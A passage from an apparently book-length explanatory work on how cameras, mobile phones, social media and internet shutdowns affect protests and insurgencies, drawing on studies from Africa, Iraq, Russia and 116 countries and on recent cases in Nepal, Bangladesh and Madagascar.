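Democracies also use the technology on crowds. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) has a chapter on facial recognition that covers its use at protests and in Brazil, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and the United Kingdom. The group, which campaigns against surveillance, argues that such tools have a "chilling effect", in which people stay away from protests or keep quiet because they fear reprisals. This is plausible but hard to measure, because footage of a protest doesn't show who stayed away.

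In an early British case, police in Cardiff scanned faces near a protest at an arms fair in March 2018. One of the protesters, Ed Bridges, took the police to court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the scanning unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The ruling did not ban the technology, and British police have since used it much more widely.

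Live scanning also produces many false matches in large crowds. If a system wrongly matched one passer-by in 1,000 to someone on a police list, a crowd of 100,000 would produce about 100 false alarms. Police can avoid stopping innocent people by searching recorded footage later, when they have time to check each match. This may be worse for protesters, who can go home safely and find out weeks later that the police know they were there.

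A state that can identify protesters may still not punish them. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the government ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to find those who attended, who risked fines of up to about €500. That June, by most estimates, at least 100,000 people marched in Budapest, making it the city's largest Pride ever. In July the police announced that they would not punish those who took part. Software could perhaps have identified most of the crowd at little expense, but fining 100,000 people would have been a political disaster. The threat would have been much more believable if only 500 people had come.

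### When protesters film themselves

When protesters publish pictures of a protest, police can identify people without using their own cameras. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of this on a public Telegram channel, identified Glukhin and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about $300. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights, and accepted that the police had used facial recognition to identify him from the pictures and to locate him. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, so the ruling gave other Russian protesters little protection.

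The largest case of cameras helping a state identify people followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the building to stop Congress from confirming his election loss. Many filmed themselves, and some livestreamed footage that became the main evidence against them. Investigators and online volunteers matched faces and clothing across the videos, which helped prosecutors charge more than 1,500 people.

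On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump gave clemency to nearly all of the defendants. Most people still believed the recordings, but the man responsible for federal punishment was now on the defendants' side. The federal government's treatment of the Minneapolis videos a year later fits the same pattern.

Protesters can make themselves harder to identify. Many in Hong Kong wore masks in 2019, until the government banned masks at protests, and in 2020 Signal added a tool that blurs faces in photographs. But blurring takes time, and a clip has the most effect while people are still deciding whether to join in. Blurring can also remove what a court would need to identify a witness or an attacker, though a careful filmer can publish a blurred copy and store the original safely. In the earlier example, the police's job would have been much harder if Ana had spent an hour blurring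 her clip.

### What synthetic video does to real video

Anyone can now generate a convincing fake video of a police beating from a written description. Until recently, that took actors or a special-effects studio. Fake videos can mislead people, but they also give officials a new way to dismiss real ones. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in work published in 2019.

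The best experiments on whether politicians can dismiss real scandals as fake are somewhat reassuring. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's claim that the story was fake. The claim won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, when most people had never seen a convincing synthetic video, so the result may no longer hold.

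Minneapolis was an early test of whether people would still believe real footage when fakes were also circulating. After Good's death, people online used AI to "unmask" the agent who had shot her. The program could not recover the face under his mask, so it generated one, and users then accused an unrelated man. Later that month, the White House posted a photograph of an arrested protester, Nekima Levy Armstrong, altered to make her appear to be sobbing. Neither side's fakes seem to have stopped people from believing the real videos of the shootings.

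This was probably because there were so many videos. *The Minnesota Star Tribune* reviewed more than six videos of Pretti's death along with witnesses' accounts. A forger would have had to show the same people making the same movements from every angle, and then find witnesses to support the story. Synthetic video is a bigger threat to the credibility of a single clip from a prison or a remote village, where nobody else was filming and the witnesses are afraid to speak. Holliday's tape was nearly the only footage of the King beating, so today the officers' lawyers might suggest that it was AI-generated.

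Some manufacturers now sell cameras that attach a digital signature to each file, using the same kind of mathematics as public-key encryption. Anyone can check that the file has not changed since the camera made it. The signature cannot show whether the scene was staged, and many websites remove it when people upload a video. If courts and newspapers come to expect signatures, they may start to doubt genuine clips from cheaper phones without them. A signature that can be traced to a particular camera could also lead the police to the person who filmed them.

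## Did mobile phones help protesters and insurgents or the governments they opposed?

Mobile phones could make calls and send texts long before most could film or post video, and for many Africans they were the first telephones they had. In 2008 food prices rose by about 12% in both Senegal and neighbouring Mali, and both economies slowed. Senegal, where phone coverage had reached 74%, had food riots in 2007 and 2008, while Mali, with 7% coverage, had none. In Mozambique, text messages calling for "a great day of strike" circulated for several days before riots over the price of bread, water and minibus rides.

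Manacorda and Tesei give these examples but do not rely on them, because Senegal and Mali differ in many ways besides their phone masts. The main study instead compares small areas within the same country.

### Why phones increased protest only in bad years

Manacorda and Tesei divided almost all of Africa into 10,409 squares, each about 55 kilometres across and home to 84,000 people on average. For each year from 1998 to 2012, they combined phone companies' coverage maps with news reports of protests. The share of Africans with mobile coverage rose from about 9% to 64% over the period. Nearly all of this coverage was 2G, which carried calls, texts and only very basic internet access.

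They used lightning as an instrumental variable for coverage. In a square with one standard deviation more lightning, coverage grew by about a quarter of a percentage point less each year, or 3.75 points less over 15 years. That difference is small next to the continental rise of 55 points, so the method uses little of the variation in coverage and its estimates are not very precise.

On average, mobile phone coverage had no detectable effect on protest, but it mattered when the economy slowed. When a country's growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 percentage points more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. For example, if protests rose by 10% in an area without coverage, the estimates imply a rise of 18 to 33% in an area with full coverage. The top of the range comes from a large database that a computer program compiles from the news,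 and the bottom from two smaller ones that researchers compile by hand.

African economies grew by 4.9% a year on average in this period, which explains why phones made no difference overall. But 60% of the countries had at least one year in which incomes shrank. The effect of phones during recessions was larger in cities, in autocracies and in countries where the state controlled the traditional media. It remained when Manacorda and Tesei left out the Arab Spring and the few places with faster mobile internet. When they allowed for the possibility that population, rainfall, temperature and local wealth might also change how an area reacts to a recession, the estimates remained large, but two of the three were no longer statistically significant.

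Afrobarometer, a survey that asked people in 27 countries whether they had protested in the past year, offers some evidence of why phones mattered. In downturns, phone users were no more likely than others to be out of work, but they were more likely to distrust the president. They also seemed more likely to say that the national economy had got much worse, though the evidence for this is weaker. This fits the idea that phones spread information.

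The survey also suggested that phones helped people coordinate. When the share of local people protesting rose by 10 percentage points, a person without a phone became about 6.5 points more likely to protest. For phone users the increase was about 3.6 points larger, though that difference could be due to chance. In what they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate, Manacorda and Tesei attribute roughly half of the phones' effect to information and half to coordination. The estimate must be very rough, because if everyone had a phone, their figures would mean that each extra protester brought out at least one more, and the crowd would never stop growing.

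Christensen and Garfias (2018), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, found a more general effect by applying difference-in-differences to the spread of mobile phone coverage around the world between 2007 and 2014. Coverage raised the probability of a protest by more than half its average level. For example, if 2 in 100 places would normally have a protest in a given period, coverage would raise that to more than 3.

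They propose that phones do this partly by making it easier to organise and partly by discouraging repression. A government that beats protesters in an isolated town may anger only that town, but if the town has phones, the news can anger the whole country. Knowing this, the government holds back, and protesting becomes safer. In support, they found that coverage had a larger effect when it connected a place to a larger share of the country's citizens. But a larger network also makes it easier to organise, so this result doesn't clearly separate the two explanations.

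The two studies have conflicting results on whether phones encourage protest in ordinary years. They cover different places and years. Companies also tend to build masts in places that are already growing and changing, which could bias a difference-in-differences comparison more than one based on lightning. The evidence that phones help protesters when people already have a grievance is therefore stronger than the evidence that phones always help.

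African governments let the networks spread anyway. In their summary for Microeconomic Insights, Manacorda and Tesei suggest that rulers weighed the risk of unrest against the economic benefits, as the Ottoman sultans may have done with the printing press. Unlike the sultans, African rulers could also switch the technology off for a few days, as Mozambique's government did with text messages.

### Did phones spread violence or only news of it?

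Insurgents face some of the same problems as protesters. Fighting is dangerous, and everyone on the rebels' side benefits from a victory whether or not they fought, so each person is tempted to leave the fighting to others. Pierskalla and Hollenbach argue in *Technology and Collective Action* (2013) that phones help rebel leaders keep track of their fighters and supporters, and help scattered units attack and retreat together. They expected phones to matter more to rural rebels than to urban protesters, who can already meet and talk.

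They used squares of the same size as Manacorda and Tesei's, but counted armed conflict instead of protest. Their main measure was whether a square had at least one recorded deadly event in 2008. 3.3% of squares did, and 37% of squares had phone coverage the year before. For a square that was average in other respects, the chance of conflict was about 1% without coverage and 1.5% with it. When they followed the same squares over three years, new coverage was associated with a rise of a little over 1 percentage point. In most of their main comparisons, phones were associated with a 0.5 to 1 point higher chance of conflict, which is small in absolute terms but large compared with the starting level.

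Their instrumental variable is less convincing. They used the quality of each country's business regulation, on the grounds that good regulation attracts phone companies and should not otherwise affect conflict. But well-regulated countries probably differ from others in ways that also affect violence. The resulting estimates of 18 to 29 percentage points are also hard to believe when so few squares had any conflict at all.

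The main objection to the study is that phones may have changed what reporters heard about. If ten remote districts each have one killing a year, journalists might hear of three before phone masts go up and six afterwards, because people can now phone relatives in the city. Recorded conflict would double, but the number of killings would not have changed. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) raised this problem in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* They also noted that news reports often give only the nearest large town as the location of an attack. Large towns get phone coverage first, so rural violence can be wrongly recorded in areas with phones.

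Pierskalla and Hollenbach had anticipated the first problem. They counted only events in which somebody died, because these are harder to miss than a strike or a march. They also found that the effect of phones was weaker far from the capital. If the result came only from better reporting, the effect should have been strongest in remote areas, where news had been scarcest. Finally, they found that the database's map of Sierra Leone's civil war, fought before there was local phone coverage, looked much like one based on a household survey about the violence.

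These answers are reasonable, but comparing maps of one country by eye can't establish how good the reporting was across Africa. Shapiro and Weidmann calculated that reporting bias would have to be very large to explain the whole result. Their conclusion that the true effect was probably smaller than the published one seems fair.

### What happened when Iraq got phone masts

Shapiro and Weidmann found the opposite in Iraq. At the start of 2004, less than a tenth of Iraqis lived in areas with mobile coverage. Five years later one company, Zain, had more than 10 million subscribers. Those years also included the worst of the insurgency against the Iraqi government and the American-led coalition that supported it.

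The two political scientists obtained the locations and starting dates of 2,416 of Zain's masts and the coalition's records of about 169,000 attacks. The reporting problem is much less serious here than in Africa, because soldiers wrote these records and would usually have known they had been attacked whether or not nearby villagers had phones.

Some masts brought coverage to new areas, while others only added capacity where phones already worked. Shapiro and Weidmann compared attacks around both kinds in the 120 days before and after each mast began operating. Attacks dropped around the masts that brought new coverage, by about 40% of the average level in those areas. If the company had just been good at guessing where violence was about to decline, attacks should have dropped around both kinds. A mast cost only $50,000 to $200,000 to build.

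The comparison is valid only if the timing of construction had little to do with the fighting. The engineers who built the network said they could work even in violent cities such as Fallujah, and that delays came mostly from officials and arguments over who owned the land. Construction slowed during the worst violence of 2006 and 2007, but the main result held when Shapiro and Weidmann excluded that period.

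Attacks also fell in a ring four kilometres wide around the newly covered areas, so insurgents did not just move their attacks nearby, but they may have changed their methods. Roadside bombings declined most clearly, while mortar and rocket attacks, which insurgents could launch from outside the area, appear to have risen slightly. The effect was smaller across whole districts. About two extra masts were associated with 10% fewer attacks in the following month, and the effect faded after about two months.

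Phones could have helped the coalition in two ways. First, American forces could find senior insurgents by listening to calls and tracking phones. Tracking helped them kill Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in 2006. Second, civilians could use phones to send tips. The occupation authorities set aside nearly $10 million to advertise a national hotline, which they promoted as a way to "fight the war in secret". Anyone who walked into an army base risked being seen by a neighbour and killed, but a person with a mobile could call from a back room or send a text.

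The records that would show whether interception or tips mattered more are secret, so Shapiro and Weidmann looked at where attacks fell. Interception mostly catches leaders who operate over a wide area, so it should reduce violence across a district but not especially around each new mast. Tips concern what people see near their homes, so they should reduce violence close to the mast as well. Attacks fell at both scales, which suggests that tips mattered more. They also fell most in Sunni areas, where the coalition had the fewest informants and insurgents were best at punishing informants, which supports the same conclusion. This evidence is indirect, and interception could still account for some of the fall.

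Shapiro and Weidmann expect similar results wherever security forces can act on what they learn. The coalition had helicopters, surveillance equipment and well over 100,000 troops. An African police post with one working vehicle might receive the same call and be unable to respond until the next day. Pierskalla and Hollenbach also think this difference could explain why the two studies disagree. This is the most plausible explanation so far, but nobody has tested it by measuring both phone coverage and state capacity across many wars.

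### When would each side want the phones to work?

Iraqi insurgents often attacked water and electricity supplies but spared the phone network, and even threatened companies that were slow to put up masts. They used phones to coordinate ambushes and detonate bombs. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the Taliban ordered companies to turn masts off at night, when villagers could most safely call in tips, and blew up some that stayed on. The largest phone company often had to switch masts on or off at the request of local Taliban commanders, which gave the insurgents some control over the network.

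Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security* (2015), built a mathematical model to work out when phones help each side. It describes a contest over one area, such as a village. The rebels move first and choose how much violence to prepare, because attacks take time to organise. The villagers then decide how much to tell the government, which they can do at the last minute. Finally, chance determines who controls the village, with odds that depend on what the government knows:

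p = γ × (i + e)

Here p is the probability that the government gains control, i is the information villagers share, and e is what the government learns in other ways, including interception. The government's ability to turn information into control is γ. All four lie between 0 and 1, and i + e cannot exceed 1.

In a hypothetical case, the government is good at acting on information, so γ is 0.8, and interception gives it a quarter of everything there is to know. If the villagers stay silent, the government has a 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% chance of winning the village. If they tell it everything, the chance is 80%. Informing is dangerous, so the villagers do it only if the rebels become unbearable, say at more than 10 attacks a month. The rebels would like to carry out 15 but stop at 10, because going further would cut their chance of holding the village from 80% to 20%.

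Then a company builds a phone mast. Calling the army is now safer, so the villagers will tolerate only 6 attacks before informing on the rebels. The rebels can also coordinate more easily, which raises the number of attacks they would like to carry out from 15 to 20. But they cut back to 6 to keep the villagers from informing. Violence falls although nobody has called the hotline, so a count of tips could badly understate how much a hotline reduces violence.

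If the government is poor at using information, the same mast can increase violence instead. With γ at 0.2, informing reduces the rebels' chance of holding the village only from 95% to 80%. They may put up with informers and carry out 18 attacks instead of the 10 they would have carried out before. Violence also rises if the villagers support the rebels and would tolerate 30 attacks, because then nothing stops the rebels from carrying out all 20.

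The effect of phones also depends heavily on how people communicated before. In the Niger Delta, people already had good local networks that the police could not easily watch, so Shapiro and Siegel would expect phones to help the rebels organise only a little but give the government a new source of information. In Syria's civil war, the government was bad at finding individual rebels, so they would expect the loss of phone service in rebel areas mainly to make it harder for rebels to organise, and so to reduce violence.

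The model suits Iraq better than much of Africa. It assumes that a government with perfect information could nearly always take control, and Shapiro and Siegel say it should not be applied to very weak states such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. They suggest another way to reconcile the statistical studies. Phones might make an area more likely to have any violence at all, as in Africa, but reduce the amount where a war is already under way, as in Iraq.

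They also offer an explanation for the insurgents' opposite policies. Al-Qaeda in Iraq attacked Shia targets partly to provoke revenge against Sunnis, which it hoped would drive Sunnis to organise and fight. To do that, Sunnis had to be able to communicate. The Taliban wanted to build support gradually without attracting the army's attention, so villagers with phones were a threat. If the Iraq study is right, the insurgents there miscalculated, since the network they protected made it harder for them to fight.

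### Location records

Tips depend on people willing to help the government, but a phone also reveals its owner's location without anyone's cooperation. As in Ana's case, police can ask the phone company for every number that was near a protest. More than 150 countries now require people to register their SIM cards, which lets police match those numbers to names. Thailand tightened its identification rules for mobile phones in 2005 because it believed separatist insurgents were benefiting from the phones.

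Police can also collect the identity numbers of nearby phones' SIM cards without the phone company's help, by using a portable device that imitates a mast and gets the phones to connect to it. This is easiest on 2G, where phones don't check that the mast or the network behind it is genuine.

The best-known use of location data against a crowd came in Kyiv, during the protests against President Viktor Yanukovych. On 21 January 2014, people near the clashes between protesters and police received the text message "Dear subscriber, you are registered as a participant in a mass disturbance." A law that increased the penalties for such protests had just come into force. Ukraine's phone companies denied sending the message or giving the authorities their customers' locations, and one of them, Kyivstar, blamed a fake phone mast. But a court had ordered Kyivstar to tell the police which phones had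 been switched on outside a courthouse during a protest earlier that month.

The text did not clear the streets of protesters, who were fighting the police again within hours, and Yanukovych fled the capital a month later. By then the crowds were large and the government was losing control, so many people may have doubted that it could punish everyone on the list. The message could also have reached residents and passers-by, since a phone's location doesn't show what its owner was doing there.

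Location records are more dangerous to protesters after a government has regained control. In December 2010, police in Minsk broke up a large demonstration against Belarus's disputed election and arrested more than 600 people. In the following weeks, the security service questioned others whose phones had been near the demonstration. In Beijing in November 2022, police contacted people who had attended a protest against Covid restrictions and told some of them that their phones' locations showed they had been there. The government began lifting the restrictions within two weeks, but police later detained several of the protesters.

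Democracies use such records too. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the FBI obtained location data from Google that initially covered more than 5,000 devices. Google has since moved this kind of location history onto users' own phones, where Google cannot search it for the police. A phone company can't do the same, because its network has to track each phone's location.

Protesters can leave their phones at home or switch them off before they set out. But then they can't warn one another that the police are coming, call a lawyer or film an arrest.

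## Does social media cause protest and loss of trust in government?

The phones in most of the African studies carried little more than calls and texts. Faster networks later brought social media, which let people post to hundreds of acquaintances and see what others were planning. Like phones, social media could increase protest by informing people or by helping them coordinate. The best evidence on protest comes from Russia and suggests that coordination mattered more. The best evidence on trust comes from surveys in 116 countries, where mobile internet reduced trust in government, but only if the internet was uncensored.

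### How Pavel Durov's fellow students affected protests in Russia

Russia held parliamentary elections on 4 December 2011, and widespread fraud favoured the ruling party, United Russia. The party averaged 36% of the vote at polling stations where researchers had randomly assigned an independent observer, and 47% elsewhere. The following weekend, people protested in cities across the country. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) tests whether VK, Russia's most popular social network, led more people to protest.

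They used an accident in VK's history. Pavel Durov launched the site in October 2006, the year he graduated from St Petersburg State University. He invited students to join through a university forum and approved each account himself. These first users attracted friends and relatives in their home towns, so towns that had sent more students to the university in Durov's years adopted VK earlier and were still ahead in 2011.

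The three economists counted the students from each of 625 cities who were within about two years of Durov's age, and used this number as an instrumental variable for VK use. They also adjusted for the number of students who were a few years older or younger. Suppose one city happened to send five students in Durov's years and two in the years before, while a similar city sent two in Durov's years and five in the years before. The first city should have more VK users, but there is no obvious reason for its residents to be more prone to protest.

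"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence From Russia" found that having 10% more users of the social network VK in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The abstract gives the first figure as 4.6%, which understates the effect. About 13% of the cities had a protest on the weekend studied, so 10% more users would have raised the chance to about 18%. In an average city, 1,000 extra users meant roughly 50 extra protesters.

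VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before VK existed, whether in the last years of the Soviet Union, in the labour disputes of 1997 to 2002 or over social policy in 2005. The economists also repeated the first step of the calculation with students from 62 other universities. Only four of these predicted VK use better than Durov's university did, and two of the four were also in St Petersburg.

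The evidence for this result weakened in 2023, when the economists discovered that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 cities, which affected their adjustments for each city's distance from Moscow and from St Petersburg. Both are in the far west of a very wide country, so a place far from one is nearly always far from the other. With the right coordinates, the two distances were almost interchangeable, and when the calculation included both, the number of students from Durov's years no longer clearly predicted VK use. By a common rule of thumb, an instrument should score at least 10 on a test of its strength. This one scored 11 with the original coordinates and 0.7 with the corrected ones.

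Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) argue in an *Online Corrigendum* that this is a technical problem, caused by adjusting for two nearly identical distances. The instrument largely recovered when they used only one distance or added random noise to one. The noise test is not very persuasive, because noise would also hide the effect of a distance that mattered. Their preferred solution is better. It still accounts for both cities but uses driving distances instead of straight-line distances, and the instrument then scores 14.

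This version gives an effect of about 4.3 percentage points on the chance of a protest and 18% on the number of protesters, close to the original figures. But the effect on the chance of a protest could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. A simple comparison of cities gives only about half a point. The economists suggest that the kind of people who joined VK were otherwise less likely to protest, which would make the simple comparison misleading. VK very probably made protests more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain and depends partly on a choice the economists made after their first approach failed.

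### Did VK spread anger or help people organise?

VK seems to have increased support for the government. On the corrected figures, 10% more VK users in a city raised United Russia's share of the 2011 vote by about 1.9 percentage points, and Vladimir Putin's share in the presidential election three months later by about one point. This suggests that VK did not work mainly by spreading criticism, which should have reduced support for the government.

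The 2011 election was rigged, so the official results are poor evidence of what people thought, but a large survey from the weeks before the vote showed the same pattern. People in cities with more VK users were more likely to rate the government as good and improving, and to say they would vote for United Russia. VK's content helps to explain this, since most political posts were neutral and many were jokes, funny stories or poems about the country's leaders.

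The correction weakened these results too. The effect on the 2011 vote is now barely distinguishable from zero. The original study also found some evidence that VK made people less willing to say they might protest, but that result is no longer statistically significant.

Greater support for the government can coexist with more protest because only about 0.4% of the population took part in cities that had demonstrations. VK could have made its average user slightly happier with the government while helping a few hundred angry people find one another. In about two-thirds of the cities with protests, activists had set up public VK groups to organise them. VK also had a larger effect on protest in bigger cities, where organising a crowd is harder, but its effect on voting did not grow with city size.

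The economists also compared cities by how their social media users were divided between VK and Facebook. Reports of the fraud circulated widely on both networks, so people were about equally likely to see them however their city's users were divided. But a march announced on VK would reach nearly all users in a city where almost everyone used VK, and only half in a city split evenly between the two networks. Among cities of more than 100,000 people, those whose users were more divided by one standard deviation had 37% fewer protesters. Users were not randomly divided between the networks, so this is weaker evidence than the main result.

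News of the fraud must also have mattered, since people were protesting against it. The survey took place before the election, so it did not measure how opinion changed when videos of ballot-stuffing appeared. Coordination is the best-supported explanation for why some cities protested more than others, but the protests probably would not have happened without the fraud.

In a later summary, also called *Social media and protest participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova warn that the result may not apply elsewhere, because the protests took the Russian government by surprise. The government later responded, and prosecutors charged more than 30 activists after clashes at a Moscow rally in May 2012. The movement declined without achieving anything tangible. From 2012, cities with more VK users received less money from the federal budget, which suggests that the government punished places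 where people had protested. Durov, who had refused to block opposition groups, lost control of VK in 2014.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied mobile internet as a whole rather than one website. 3G networks were the first to let people easily browse the web and watch or upload videos by phone. The economists combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup's interviews of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Using difference-in-differences, they compared changes in opinion between regions that gained coverage quickly and those that gained it slowly.

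Over the decade, 39% of the population of an average region gained access to 3G. This lowered the share of people with confidence in their national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share who thought corruption was widespread in the government by 1.4 points, from 77%. A broader measure of trust in government combines these two questions with others about the courts and the honesty of elections. The decade of 3G expansion lowered this measure by as much as a rise of 2.2 percentage points in unemployment would.

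Companies might have built networks first in places where people were already losing faith in the government. To check this, the economists looked at regions where coverage jumped by more than 50 percentage points in a single year. Approval fell just after the jump and had not been falling before it. They also used lightning as an instrumental variable, as Manacorda and Tesei had done for older phones, and got a larger effect, equivalent to that of a 4.6-point rise in unemployment. That estimate relies mostly on poorer countries, where lightning delays construction more.

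Confidence in the local police did not change, so 3G had not made people more negative about everything. People can judge the local police from experience, but they usually need someone to tell them what a minister has done. The older 2G networks didn't reduce approval of government, although they had helped Africans to protest during recessions. As in Russia, a technology can help a determined minority to organise without changing what the majority thinks.

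3G lowered approval of the government only where the internet was not censored. In heavily censored countries, more people went online when 3G arrived, but their opinion of the government did not change. Access to independent political information therefore seems to have mattered more than internet use, though some people in censored countries may also have hidden their distrust from interviewers. Approval fell furthest where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television, presumably because people learned things online that they could not have learned elsewhere.

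VK seems to have improved Russians' opinion of their government even though the Russian internet was largely uncensored at the time. The two studies can both be right, because VK was a single site and the posts on it were mostly harmless to the government. A 3G phone also gave access to the rest of the internet, including YouTube, where a film about the alleged corruption of the prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, appeared in 2017.

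### Why clean governments gained approval and populists gained votes

In the few least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government. Guriev and colleagues attribute this to people's earlier expectations. Suppose people who know little about their government assume officials steal 10% of public money. They will think less of the government if they learn online that the true figure is 20%, but more of it if the figure is 2%, even though they are still reading about corruption.

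By the same reasoning, a scandal should change more minds where scandals are rare. The economists tested this with an index of corruption incidents the International Monetary Fund had compiled from analysts' reports. Like the Panama Papers, these incidents raised people's perception of corruption more in regions with 3G, and 3G made the most difference in countries with relatively little corruption. Much of the distrust that 3G caused was therefore probably justified, though the economists had no data to test how much false stories contributed.

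They also studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies between 2007 and 2018. In an average district, 3G coverage rose from 37% to 90% of the population over the decade. That increase reduced the governing party's vote share by about 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. These populists were challengers in the sense used here, though some had little respect for courts or a free press. Populists who were in government also lost votes.

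Disillusionment with the government explains why the governing party lost votes, but not why only populists won them. Voters who read about corruption may have blamed the whole political establishment, including mainstream opposition parties that had governed before. But this doesn't explain why Green parties, which had rarely led a government, also failed to gain. Populists may also have gained because angry, simple messages about a corrupt elite do well on social media, and populists are more willing to supply them.

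Research on Italy supports the idea that social media in particular helped populists. Broadband at first led Italians to vote less, apparently because online entertainment distracted them from politics, and no party clearly benefited. From about 2008, as social media spread, broadband helped the populist Five Star Movement. Guriev and colleagues leave the exact mechanism to future research.

### Crowds and tweets in Egypt

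Online anger is easy to measure, but governments can often ignore it. *The Power of the Street* (Daron Acemoglu, Tarek Hassan and Ahmed Tahoun, 2017) used Egyptian share prices to separate the effects of online anger from those of street protests. Crowds in Cairo's Tahrir Square helped force out President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, and protests continued for more than two years as the army, the Muslim Brotherhood and Mubarak's old allies competed for power.

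Some Egyptian companies had ties to one of these groups. These ties are valuable if a group in power gives its friends contracts, cheap land or protection from competitors. If investors expect fewer favours, they will pay less for a connected company's shares. The three economists therefore compared the share prices of connected and unconnected companies on days with larger and smaller crowds.

When more people protested, companies connected to the group then in power lost value relative to companies without connections. A crowd of 500,000 was associated with a relative fall of about 0.8%. Companies connected to the other two groups did not gain, so investors apparently didn't think political favours would pass to a rival. They seem to have expected large crowds to make it harder for whoever was in power to enrich their friends.

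Discontent on Twitter predicted protests in the square. But investors responded to the number of protesters, and once the economists accounted for that number, the tweets had no separate effect on share prices. Enikolopov and colleagues point out that this study followed people who were already on Twitter, so it can't show what would have happened if Egyptians had never had social media. Tweets may have helped bring people to the square, or the same anger may have led to both the tweets and the protests.

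### How Nepal's government fell

In September 2025 a ban on social media set off the protests that brought down Nepal's government. For weeks, young Nepalis had been sharing videos that contrasted the luxurious lives of politicians' children with those of ordinary people, many of whom have to go abroad to find work. On 4 September the government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and Discord, because they had not registered with the authorities. It said it was enforcing a court ruling and fighting fake accounts. Critics thought the government wanted to silence them.

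The ban was a clear case of Shirky's conservative dilemma. It affected families who used the apps to call relatives overseas and businesses that sold through Facebook, as well as people who posted about corruption. It also did little to stop activists organising. TikTok had registered, so it kept working, and many people reached the blocked platforms through virtual private networks, which route a user's traffic through another country. Activists used Instagram and Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers, to publicise a protest in Kathmandu on 8 September.

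Thousands came, many of them in school or college uniform. When some tried to enter the parliament grounds, the police opened fire. Security forces killed 19 people that day, according to *A generational change in Nepali politics* (Rana, 2026). The home minister resigned and the government lifted the ban that night, but the prime minister, KP Sharma Oli, refused to accept responsibility.

The next day much larger and angrier crowds burned the parliament, the supreme court and the main government complex, and attacked politicians in their homes. Oli resigned, and by evening the army was patrolling the capital. More than 70 people died in all. Social media had helped the young organisers gather a crowd, but they could not control it. They had called for a peaceful protest and disowned the arson.

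They then debated candidates for interim prime minister on a Discord server with more than 100,000 members, and held a poll there. About half of the voters chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice known for opposing corruption. Fewer than 10,000 people voted, in a country of about 30 million, and nobody could verify who they were or whether they lived in Nepal. The poll had no legal force, but it gave the organisers a name to take to the president and the army chief, who were looking for someone the protesters would accept. Karki took office on 12 September, and the president dissolved parliament and called an election for March 2026.

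The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won by a landslide. Its candidate for prime minister was Balendra Shah, a 35-year-old rapper and engineer who had been mayor of Kathmandu. He took office on 27 March, and the next morning his government detained Oli and the former home minister.

Nepal's new leaders have since faced some of the criticism they once directed at the old ones. Shah's government issued 13 ordinances, temporary laws that bypass parliament, in less than eight months, even though it had nearly two-thirds of the seats in the lower house, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Balendra Shah administration goes fast with ordinances* (2026). Columnists at the newspaper have objected to forced evictions (*The Balendra Shah government has a strong mandate*, 2026) and to the removal of the police chief and the detention of journalists (*Who is the real prime minister?*, 2026).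 The government says it is moving quickly to reform the state, according to the newspaper's *Four and a half months on, Shah government faces questions over governance* (2026).

Nobody can measure how much social media contributed to this, because there is no similar Nepal without it to compare. The ban gave people a shared grievance and a reason to act at the same moment, and the videos had already made many of them angry. But the killings did more than any post to turn a protest of thousands into the uprising that forced Oli out.

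### Bangladesh and Madagascar

Young people also organised partly online in Bangladesh and Madagascar, and in both countries the leader fled. These cases are famous because governments fell, so they cannot show how often such protests succeed.

In Bangladesh, students began protesting in July 2024 against a rule that reserved 30% of government jobs for the families of veterans of the 1971 war of independence. The government shut down the internet for days, but the protests grew into a movement against the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. As in Nepal, killings spread the anger far beyond the original complaint. The United Nations estimated that as many as 1,400 people died, most of them shot by security forces. Hasina fled to India on 5 August, after the army proved unwilling to keep firing on the crowds. An interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus ran the country until an election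 in February 2026. Unlike Nepalis, Bangladeshis then returned an established party, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, to power.

Protests over constant water and power cuts began in Madagascar on 25 September 2025, about two weeks after Oli's resignation. The organisers used Facebook and Discord, and borrowed the pirate flag from the Japanese comic *One Piece* that protesters in Nepal and Indonesia had used. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed the cabinet within days, but the protests went on. In October an elite army unit that had helped Rajoelina take power in 2009 joined the protesters, and he left the country. The unit's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, became president on 17 October and promised elections within two years.

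## How do governments control populations through the internet?

An internet shutdown is a government order to cut or slow internet or phone service. It is the least selective way to control people through the internet, because it also cuts off businesses and the government's supporters. The governments of Bangladesh and Nepal both tried to cut off their opponents' communications, and both fell soon afterwards. Iran's government imposed a far more complete blackout in January 2026, and within a week the protests had almost stopped. Governments with more skill or time can delete selected posts, read what people write, or get their allies to buy the websites people use.

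### Egypt's five days offline

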